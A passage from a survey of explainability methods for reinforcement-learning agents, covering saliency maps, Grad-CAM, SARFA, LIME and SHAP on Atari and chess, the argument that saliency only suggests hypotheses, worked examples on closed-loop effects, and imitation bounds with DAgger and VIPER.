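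Forty people judged whether a set of these maps belonged to a five-second clip they had just seen, and were right 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Half then predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move from maps, and half from ordinary screenshots. The groups did about equally well, at 58.0% and 56.5%. The maps helped in two of the ten situations, and the screenshots were better in another. In one situation where the maps helped, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some dots. Since the maps replaced the screenshots, the experiment does not show whether having both would help.

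### Grad-CAM on Atari agents

In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) adapted Grad-CAM by replacing the class score with the logit of the chosen action. In BeamRider, their agents fired all three torpedoes at the start of each level instead of saving them for the powerful enemy at the end. Before the torpedoes were fired, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the torpedo icons in the corner of the screen, even when the chosen action would not fire one. This suggests that the icons affected the agents' decisions throughout, which would have been hard to guess from their play.

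These frames came from a game that one of the researchers had played, so that the comparison would not favour either agent's way of playing. As a result, the maps explain choices in situations that the agents themselves might rarely reach. For example, an agent that always fires its torpedoes at once seldom sees a screen with all three left.

Weitkamp and colleagues' Seaquest agent never learned to surface for air, and its Grad-CAM maps did not highlight the oxygen gauge. They suggested that the agent had not connected the gauge with the end of the game. But Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM failed to show the gauge for their agents too, and counted this as a weakness of the method compared with Guided Backpropagation. They also found that Grad-CAM's maps were often inverted, especially for poorly trained agents. An object's absence from a Grad-CAM map is therefore weak evidence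 that the agent ignores it.

### Explaining one action and not the others

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argued that earlier masking methods highlight features that have little to do with the chosen action. Removing a chess program's queen, for example, may lower the value of every move, even when the queen plays no part in the chosen one. Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), removes one piece at a time and combines a measure of specificity with a measure of relevance.

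The first, specificity, is the fall in the chosen move's share of the total when softmax converts Q-values into proportions:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Here â is the chosen move and s′ is the position without the piece. The second measure, relevance, is K = 1/(1 + D), where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much the relative probabilities of the *other* moves have changed. K is 1 if they have not changed and approaches 0 as the change grows. The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

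Suppose a program can choose among three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first:

| Piece removed | New Q-values | ½(V − V′)² | Fall in Q of chosen move | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The value-based score that Greydanus and colleagues used for the critic rates all three pieces alike. The object score of Iyer and colleagues rates the queen as important, though removing it does not change the choice among moves. SARFA scores the queen at zero and ranks the knight, which specifically supports the chosen move, above the pawn, whose removal makes a different move attractive.

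Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, in 78 seconds on average, and 72.41% with SARFA's maps, in 67 seconds. They solved 40.84% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues and 24.60% with those of Iyer and colleagues. The last figure is puzzling because the paper's text describes these maps as marginally better than none. SARFA's maps also agreed well with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles.

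The large differences show that the choice of formula matters and that a poor map can be worse than none. But the program was Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches ahead, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its moves were also the solutions to the puzzles, so a map of the relevant pieces served as a hint. The experiment therefore measured how well the maps help people find good moves, not how well they help people detect a policy's bad reasons. Puri and colleagues also acknowledged that SARFA cannot show that an empty square matters, that it scores each piece separately even when pieces work together, and that an explanation of one position may not apply to another.

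### Editing the network to check an attribution

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further and used attribution to predict the effects of changing the policy. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The coin was the only reward, so the critic's output was roughly the probability of finishing the level. They used Integrated Gradients to divide this output among the activations of a hidden layer. They then grouped the activations into features, which responded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

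By following these attributions through whole runs, the researchers could explain some of the agent's rare failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped too far. They also found errors that did not affect its behaviour. For one step, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin.

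To check their reading of the buzzsaw feature, they altered the network's weights so that later layers no longer received it, and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures due to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. This is the best evidence in favour of attribution on a policy, because the predicted effect appeared over thousands of complete runs, but it depended on running the edited policy and not on the attribution alone. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed because of them on 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them, which the attribution had not shown.

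Hilton and colleagues advised reading attributions with care. For instance, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. A network that should raise its estimate by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The predictions would be much the same, but the second network's attribution would make the wall look like a bad sign. The method also worked less well on agents that had memorised their training levels. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% in agents trained on 100. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest that attributions may be hardest to read for agents that have learned shortcuts.

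### LIME and SHAP on current policies

LIME needs little adaptation when a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) treats the choice as classification and fits LIME's surrogate to the policy around one state. In environments with discrete states, *STACHE* (2025) avoids the surrogate's approximation error by running the policy on neighbouring states. It finds the region in which the action stays the same and the smallest change to the state that would alter the action. Competent policies tended to have narrow regions for actions that need precision, such as picking something up, and broad ones for general navigation, so the size of a region can help a developer spot brittle behaviour.

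Researchers in computer security also use these methods. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) applies SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to a defensive policy in 80 test cases to check whether its choices rest on spurious correlations. The SHAP values changed smoothly with the strength of the agent's beliefs about the attack, which is evidence against the policy following a simple on-off rule in those cases.

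In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn to attack a simulated company network, so that defenders can prepare for such attacks. They used SHAP and LIME to explain the agent's preference for one action, probing a Linux machine, after 10 and 25 training episodes. At episode 10, both methods spread small scores over many inputs. By episode 25, the input for successful Linux probes had the largest positive score, and inputs for failures had negative scores. Two different methods identified the same cue, which makes it more likely that the policy relied on it.

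Goel and colleagues also note that SHAP and LIME describe what drives a decision at one point in training, but not how the preference developed or whether learning is becoming unstable. They add that LIME depends on how well its surrogate fits. They rated both methods low for diagnosing problems in training, and gave a high rating to their own method, which tracks signals during training. The comparison favours their method because it was designed for that purpose, and they describe the approaches as complementary. They also used it to choose which action to explain, since neither SHAP nor LIME indicates which of an agent's many decisions is worth explaining.

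## The case that saliency maps only suggest hypotheses

Greydanus and colleagues concluded from a saliency map that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that this was normal practice. They surveyed 90 papers, 11 of which made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze, so they added a food pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

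Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One was that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against a "misunderstanding". Atrey and colleagues suspect that people make such claims because they themselves learn games by sorting what they see into objects and guessing at causes. On this account, when a map highlights the ball and the paddle, people assume that the network has a concept of each and is relating the two.

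### Changing the pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues drew the agent and its game as a causal diagram, which in outline is a chain:

game state → pixels → network outputs → action → behaviour over many frames

The game state includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick. The game's software draws the pixels from that state, and the network receives only the pixels. A saliency method blurs or covers part of the image without changing the game state, so the ball will still bounce off a brick that the method has covered. Deleting the brick from the game would let the ball fly through, and all the later frames might differ.

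An intervention on the pixels can therefore produce an image that the game would never draw, and it need not change anything a person would describe in words. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
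| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

Most saliency methods use distortions. A fat-hand intervention is a clumsy one, which alters other relevant things besides the one the experimenter meant to alter. For testing an explanation, Atrey and colleagues recommend the semantics-preserving kind. They also recommend stating the explanation in a fixed form:

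{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

If the agent has learned R, changes to the game that leave X intact should leave the saliency on X much the same.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

They tried this on agents that play Breakout and Amidar, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game state. They made each map three ways: by using the Jacobian, by blurring, and by covering whole objects.

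In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks from above. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern did not return. The saliency depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its presence.

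This experiment measured only saliency. Atrey and colleagues took the result as evidence that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general, but that inference assumes that the maps show what the agent has learned, which is the point in dispute. They could have tested the claim directly by letting the agent play on from the shifted positions and recording where it sent the ball.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent was using the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score in four ways:

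- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one value from 0 to 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

Over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples, all four changed the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. Saliency on the score nevertheless stayed close to its course in the unaltered game. With object saliency, the change in reward and the change in saliency had correlations of only 0.041 to 0.274, so one accounted for at most 7.5% of the variation in the other. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, while its table of results gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The sizes are more informative in any case, because successive steps of a game are not independent observations.)

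Altering the score harmed the agent, as one would expect if the policy depended on it, so the maps were not misleading about the score's importance. But they could not show how the policy used the score, or which alterations would make the agent fail. Covering up the score may disturb the network equally whether the number beneath is right or wrong, so saliency can stay steady while the agent plays very differently. Atrey and colleagues write that behaviour is "underdetermined by salience".

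The third hypothesis came from watching the maps, where enemies near the player seemed more salient, suggesting that the agent had learned to look out for them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded each enemy's distance from the player and its object saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. The correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, with no consistent sign. They then moved enemies nearer to the player or farther away, and every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. They concluded that saliency depended on distance very weakly at best.

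### How an episode produces false stories

The blur-based maps from the same experiment are more informative, though the paper describes them only as showing no correlation. In ordinary play, saliency rose as each of the five enemies came closer, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was near zero for three, positive for a fourth, and weakly negative (−0.126) for the fifth. Some of these samples were too small to reliably show a modest effect, but the most likely explanation is that something else varied along with distance. For example, enemies may come close mainly in certain parts of the maze, and the network may respond to those parts.

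Anyone who watches saliency maps over a whole episode runs this risk, because many things change together during an episode. As a game of Breakout goes on, the score rises, the bricks disappear and a tunnel opens. If saliency on the upper part of the screen rises too, it will correlate with all three. Longer observation doesn't help if the same policy produces every frame. An agent that always digs its tunnel near the right-hand wall never produces a frame with a tunnel on the left, so watching it play cannot separate the effect of a tunnel from the effect of that part of the screen. Separating them requires intervening in the game.

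A later discovery about Pong shows that a saliency map can make a wrong explanation convincing. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle toward the ball's height, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are highly correlated. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents that make decisions using readable concepts, such as the relations between objects. These agents revealed a previously unknown fault, which was that agents were using the opponent's position to work out where to meet the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) points out that maps of ordinary deep agents nevertheless highlight the ball and both paddles, which is what one would hope to see from an agent that had understood the game.

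Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the game can expose such a shortcut. In one variation, they overwrite the console's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make no difference to a person, who doesn't need to look at the opponent at that moment, but agents that rely on the opponent do worse. The experiment supports Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion that Pong agents overfit to their opponent, although for different agents and through a different cue. Once again, the map correctly showed that the opponent's paddle influenced the network, and the mistake was in assuming what the network used it for.

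### Whether the maps match the network

Atrey and colleagues tested people's interpretations of saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) evaluated the maps without a human interpreter. It compared five methods: LIME, RISE, SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a small black square across the image. The agents played Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and each test used 1,000 frames per game.

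Huber and colleagues first ran Adebayo and colleagues' sanity check with random weights. Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept the same outlines, probably because LIME used the same patches each time. The blurring method was a more serious exception, since its maps changed little when they randomised the output layer, which most directly decides the action. They traced this to the method's formula, which adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When they kept the blur but measured only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended far more on the weights. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the original formula picks up effects unrelated to the action.

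The second was the insertion test, in which Huber and colleagues restored a hidden frame 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame). The agents output a Q-value for each action, which combines the value of the state with the action's advantage:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

In the chess example used to explain SARFA, removing the queen lowers every move's Q-value by the same amount, which changes the state's value V but no move's advantage. A saliency map based on Q-values would therefore highlight the queen, while one based on advantages would not.

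Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test on the Q-value and on the advantage separately, and hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. Their mean scores for Pac-Man were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
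| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC patches) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black, every method beat a random map, and the best one depended on the output: Occlusion Sensitivity for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, whereas the other methods regularly did. A highlighted score may thus reflect the agent's estimate of how well it is doing and have little to do with its next move. (In Amidar it evidently affected the moves as well.)

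When the test hid pixels with noise, most methods did worse than a random map on Pac-Man. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat all five methods on the advantage. Huber and colleagues had already tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen among them by this same kind of test, so careless settings don't explain the results. A method did well only if it hid pixels in much the same way as the test did. Occlusion Sensitivity with grey squares instead of black ones scored 2.98 on the Q-value when the test used noise, but only 0.32, below the random map, when the test used black. A map that ranks pixels by the effect of blacking them out may be a poor guide to the effect of scrambling them, and neither happens in the game.

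The scores also varied greatly from frame to frame, with standard deviations often as large as the means, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one method is better. Because the test restores pixels within one frame at a time, a map could pass it and still support a false explanation of what the agent does over an episode.

### Replies and later tests

In an earlier survey, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) agreed with Atrey and colleagues and described saliency as insufficient for explaining these agents because the conclusions people draw from it are so subjective. Researchers still use saliency maps, though, and Saulières lists 32 works that explain an agent's actions with them.

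One defence of saliency maps is that finding hypotheses is useful, and Atrey and colleagues agree. They recommend the maps as an exploratory tool and object only to leaving the hypotheses untested. In Amidar, the idea of changing the score came from maps that highlighted it.

The evidence against the maps is also narrow. Atrey and colleagues used two games and one training algorithm. They chose their hypotheses by watching for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, so the results do not indicate what share of the 46 published claims is false. Their agents had no memory, whereas those of Greydanus and colleagues did. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that repeated interventions would work badly on agents with memory, since these agents retain traces of the game from before each change. These limits weaken any general conclusion that maps mislead, but the 43 claims that nobody had tested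 still lack evidence.

The most constructive reply has been to use the maps differently. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency on each object and average it over 50 inputs that stay fixed throughout training. Because the inputs don't change, a rise in one object's share of the saliency must come from a change in the network. This removes one source of coincidences. They then compare agents and check the differences by experiment.

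In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks by the end of training. Agents trained with A2C and PPO, which train an actor and a critic, had about 20%. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also indicated that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

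Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents trained on it still had some saliency on the useless ball, and when given a choice of balls in 100 trials each, they sometimes went for the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

Here the maps yielded correct predictions about whole games, which is better evidence for them than any of the three case studies offers against them. But the claims are more modest, since they concern how much more or less an agent relies on an object than other agents do, not what it uses the object for. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that per-object totals can obscure relations such as distances and speeds. The Pong shortcut and the supposed wariness of nearby enemies in Amidar both involve such relations.

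Another of their experiments is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen, and its policy relied more on the sensed position of its own joints than on vision, perhaps because it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons, as would be expected if the original agents had memorised the positions. But they also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the experiment compares agents that had mastered their task with agents that had not. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test.

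All these experiments check a map against behaviour, because nobody knows what a trained network is really computing. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) begins to build a system in which the right answer is known. It rewrites the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and the result reproduces 64 games pixel for pixel. A demonstration with Space Invaders tested which parts of the screen respond to the joystick. The joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and cannot change by a tiny amount. A smoothed gradient placed all of its weight on the cannon. So far the work explains the console and not a policy that plays on it, and the paper leaves ranking attribution methods and extending the approach to trained agents for later.

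## The case that the policy alone cannot explain what the loop does

Atrey and colleagues objected to what people conclude from saliency maps, but another objection applies even when a map is perfectly faithful to the network and nobody misreads it. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM compute an explanation from the policy and one input, but what happens when the policy runs also depends on the environment. Topin and Veloso (2019) argue in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a human supervisor cannot tell from such explanations whether to trust the agent, because they leave out the actions expected to follow. Topin and Veloso did not test this claim experimentally, but a small worked example makes the argument exact.

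### One policy on two roads

A car follows a straight lane whose edge is 1 m from the centre line. At every step, wind pushes the car 0.1 m to the right. The policy receives a wind reading and steers by the same distance in the other direction, so its action is a = −(wind reading). If x is the car's distance to the right of the centre line, its next position x′ on each of two roads is

Road A: x′ = x + 0.1 + a

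Road B: x′ = 0.5x + 0.1 + a

Road A is flat, so any offset carries over to the next step. Road B slopes towards its centre, so half of the offset disappears each step. When the wind sensor works, the action is −0.1 and a car that starts in the centre stays there, so the observations and actions are identical on the two roads.

On both roads, a masking method such as LIME or SHAP replaces the wind reading with zero, which changes the action from −0.1 to 0, so the method attributes the whole action to the wind reading. Grad-CAM would do the same if the policy were a convolutional network that estimated the wind from a picture of a windsock. The policy and the current input are the same on both roads, so any method that uses only these two must give the same explanation for both.

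Now suppose the wind reading is zero for the whole run. Running the policy again from the same start with an input masked, so that the effects carry forward, is closed-loop re-execution. It gives these offsets:

| Step | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.20 m | 0.15 m |
| 5 | 0.50 m | 0.19 m |
| 10 | 1.00 m | 0.20 m |
| 11 | 1.10 m | 0.20 m |

On road A, the car crosses the edge of the lane at step 11. On road B, it settles 0.2 m from the centre, where the slope moves it back as far as the wind pushes it out. The car therefore needs the wind sensor on road A but hardly needs it on road B, and no per-frame explanation of the policy can show which road the car is on.

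Training adapts a policy to its environment, so the policy's weights may contain some information about the road, but nothing in this example requires it, since the same policy drives perfectly on both roads. Explaining the critic instead could reveal more, because the critic learns from returns, which depend on the environment. If training included off-centre positions, the critic should predict a lower return at x = 0.5 on road A than on road B. But a critic trained only on ordinary runs has never received a position other than zero, so it has no basis for distinguishing the roads.

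### How per-frame scores and results come apart

Variations on the example show several ways an input's score can differ from its effect on a run. They are simple arithmetic, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often.

Small effects can add up. Suppose that masking another input, such as the road's camber, changes the steering by only 0.01 m per step. A per-frame ranking gives this input a tenth of the wind reading's score. On road A, the car still leaves the lane, but at step 101 instead of step 11. On road B, the offset never exceeds 0.02 m.

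Later inputs can also compensate for a missing one. Suppose the policy on road A also receives the car's position and steers back by half the offset, so that a = −(wind reading) − 0.5x. With the wind reading masked, the next position is x + 0.1 − 0.5x, or 0.5x + 0.1. This is the equation for road B, so the car settles at 0.2 m and stays in its lane. In an ordinary run, the position is always zero, so replacing it with zero changes nothing and a masking method assigns it no importance. Yet the position input keeps the car in its lane when the wind sensor fails. A gradient method would assign it some importance, because the action changes by 0.5 m for each metre of offset, but would still rate the wind reading as twice as important. Researchers have begun to measure in robots how much trained policies compensate in this way.

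If a policy has memory, masking one frame may have little effect. Suppose the policy steers by the average of the last ten wind readings. Masking the current reading changes the action by only 0.01 m, because the other nine readings are still in memory. If the reading stays masked, the error grows by 0.01 m at each step until it reaches 0.1 m, and on road A the car leaves the lane at step 15. This effect is harder to account for in a recurrent network, because nobody knows in advance how long the network retains a reading.

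Finally, a method may base its scores on altered inputs that are unlike the states the policy reaches. In the original example, LIME can combine a missing wind reading with a central position, but when the sensor fails on road A, the car is 0.3 m or 0.7 m off centre. If LIME can only switch inputs off, it never samples a missing reading together with either of those positions. LIME's scores for camera images also depend on how the policy responds to grey patches, although those responses have no effect on any real run.

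### The reply that LIME is only local

Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME's surrogate is accurate near the input it explains. A defender can therefore say it is unfair to judge LIME by what happens when the car is a metre from where that input was recorded.

This reply does not apply to the original example. There, LIME would fit the surrogate a = −(wind reading), which is the policy itself and is correct everywhere. Even a completely accurate local surrogate cannot predict the result, because it contains no information about the road.

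The reply can be tested on a policy that behaves differently farther from the centre. Suppose that on road A the car also steers 0.3 m to the left whenever it is more than 0.5 m to the right of the centre. Near the centre, the surrogate a = −(wind reading) is still exact. When the wind reading is masked, the surrogate predicts that the car will leave the lane at step 11. In fact, the car reaches 0.6 m at step 6, steers back to 0.4 m, and then moves between these positions without leaving the lane. The surrogate gives the right action six times and then a wrong one, because the car has left the region where the surrogate is accurate.

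If a new surrogate were fitted at each frame, LIME would find that position matters at 0.6 m. This would correct the explanation of each action, but obtaining the frames requires running the policy on the road. LIME can therefore be defended as an explanation of one action, but not as a way to learn the result of a run.

### How errors compound

A surrogate that imitates the policy in all states would avoid the problem of locality. One could read its rules or run it in place of the network. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a surrogate to a policy, half of which use decision trees. But once the surrogate's own actions determine its inputs, small differences from the policy can grow.

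Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the T²ε worst case for programs that imitate an expert. Here the expert is the policy being explained. In the form given by Ross and colleagues, the bound is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a run of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. π\* is the expert, π̂ is the imitator, and ε is again the imitator's error rate in the states the expert visits. At each of the T steps, the imitator has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path. In the worst case, every remaining step then has a cost of 1, and there are at most T of them.

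Suppose a surrogate agrees with a policy 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) and a run has 1,000 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The expected number of wrong steps is one if errors don't affect later inputs, but about 368 if the first error is irrecoverable and every later step is also wrong. The T²ε bound is 1,000, the highest possible value for a run of this length, so it guarantees nothing. A surrogate that matches the policy on almost every frame may therefore be useless for predicting what happens over a run.

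The loop may also perform well, depending on whether the system recovers from errors. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the imitator's extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. Here ε is the imitator's error rate in the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T.

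The two roads show how much u depends on the environment. Let the cost be the distance from the centre in metres, and suppose the original policy fails to steer once. On road B, the offsets that follow are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, for a total cost of 0.2. On road A, the policy never removes the offset, so the same mistake adds 0.1 at every remaining step, for a total of up to 100 over a run of 1,000 steps, or 500 times the total on road B.

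Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is in general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that an imitator can often avoid quadratic growth in lost reward without further interaction with the expert. The imitator learns by minimising the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the imitator gave to the expert's action. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the lost reward then grows at most linearly with the length of the run. In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised loss of reward did not grow with length. However, the main results assume that the imitator can represent the expert exactly. That is reasonable when one large network imitates another, but a surrogate built to be readable is usually too simple to represent the network.

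With continuous actions such as steering angles, the problem can be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. The proof resembles the example of the two roads. It uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other, and the recorded runs do not show which system the imitator is in. The result holds for smooth imitators that choose one action at a time without much randomness. In simulations, imitators that committed to several actions at once did better, and the paper also proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent the problem.

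Except for the second bound, these results all concern imitators that learn only from recordings of the expert. Someone explaining a policy is usually better placed, because they can query the network for its action in any state with very little computation, and they often have a simulator in which to run the surrogate.

### DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues used this kind of access in DAgger (dataset aggregation), the procedure that stopped their racing kart from falling off the track. In each round, the imitator acts, the expert gives the action it would take in every state the imitator reached, and the imitator trains again on all the data collected so far. After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the imitator that performs best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor imitator does not fill the data with irrelevant states.

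A second experiment, with the game Super Mario Bros., shows why the imitator has to act for itself. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its games never included being stuck against one. An imitator trained only on those games often got stuck, and more of the expert's games did not help. With DAgger, the imitator got stuck, received the expert's action for that position and learned to get out. By the last round, it travelled on average about 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 units in a stage.

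DAgger makes the second bound applicable because it trains the imitator on the states the imitator visits, but it doesn't make u small. On road A, u grows with the length of the run, so the guarantee is still quadratic.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to turn a neural network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Their main aim was to prove safety properties, which is much easier for a tree than for a network. Their method, VIPER, follows the steps of DAgger with the network as the expert, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data. It picks each state with a probability proportional to

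V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the return lost in state s by taking the worst action once and then following the network's policy, compared with following the policy from the start. If the difference is 10 in one state and 1 in another, the first is ten times as likely to be picked. The tree therefore becomes most accurate in the states where a mistake can lose the most return. For a car on road A, those would be the states near the edge of the lane.

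Bastani and colleagues reported these results:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores for the first three are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger without the resampling needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score, about ten times as many as VIPER. The comparison supports the idea that errors matter far more in some states than in others, a difference that a count of per-frame agreements omits.

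### Matching actions and matching results

Bastani and colleagues also prove that a surrogate with fewer errors can get a lower return. Their example is essentially a corridor with a large reward through a door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The original policy walks left and turns at the door. A surrogate that always goes left differs from it only at the door but gets no reward, while one that always goes right differs almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward.

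The second surrogate is clearly the better policy, but it is worthless as an explanation because it earns the reward in a different way. A surrogate can score well without being faithful to the original policy, just as it can have a high rate of agreement with that policy without producing the same results. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), for example, reports that a decision tree fitted to a Ms. Pac-Man policy outscored the policy. The tree may be useful, but it cannot be an exact account of a policy that plays worse than the tree.

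Policies with equal scores can still behave differently, as VIPER's tree for the toy version of Pong shows. The tree scored the maximum in 50 test games, but an automated solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly predicted a fault.

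Bastani and colleagues found two ways to correct the fault. They could add a rule to the tree, or they could leave the tree unchanged and lengthen the paddle slightly, after which the solver proved that the tree never loses. The same tree can lose in one version of the game and never lose in the other, so the tree alone does not explain the difference.

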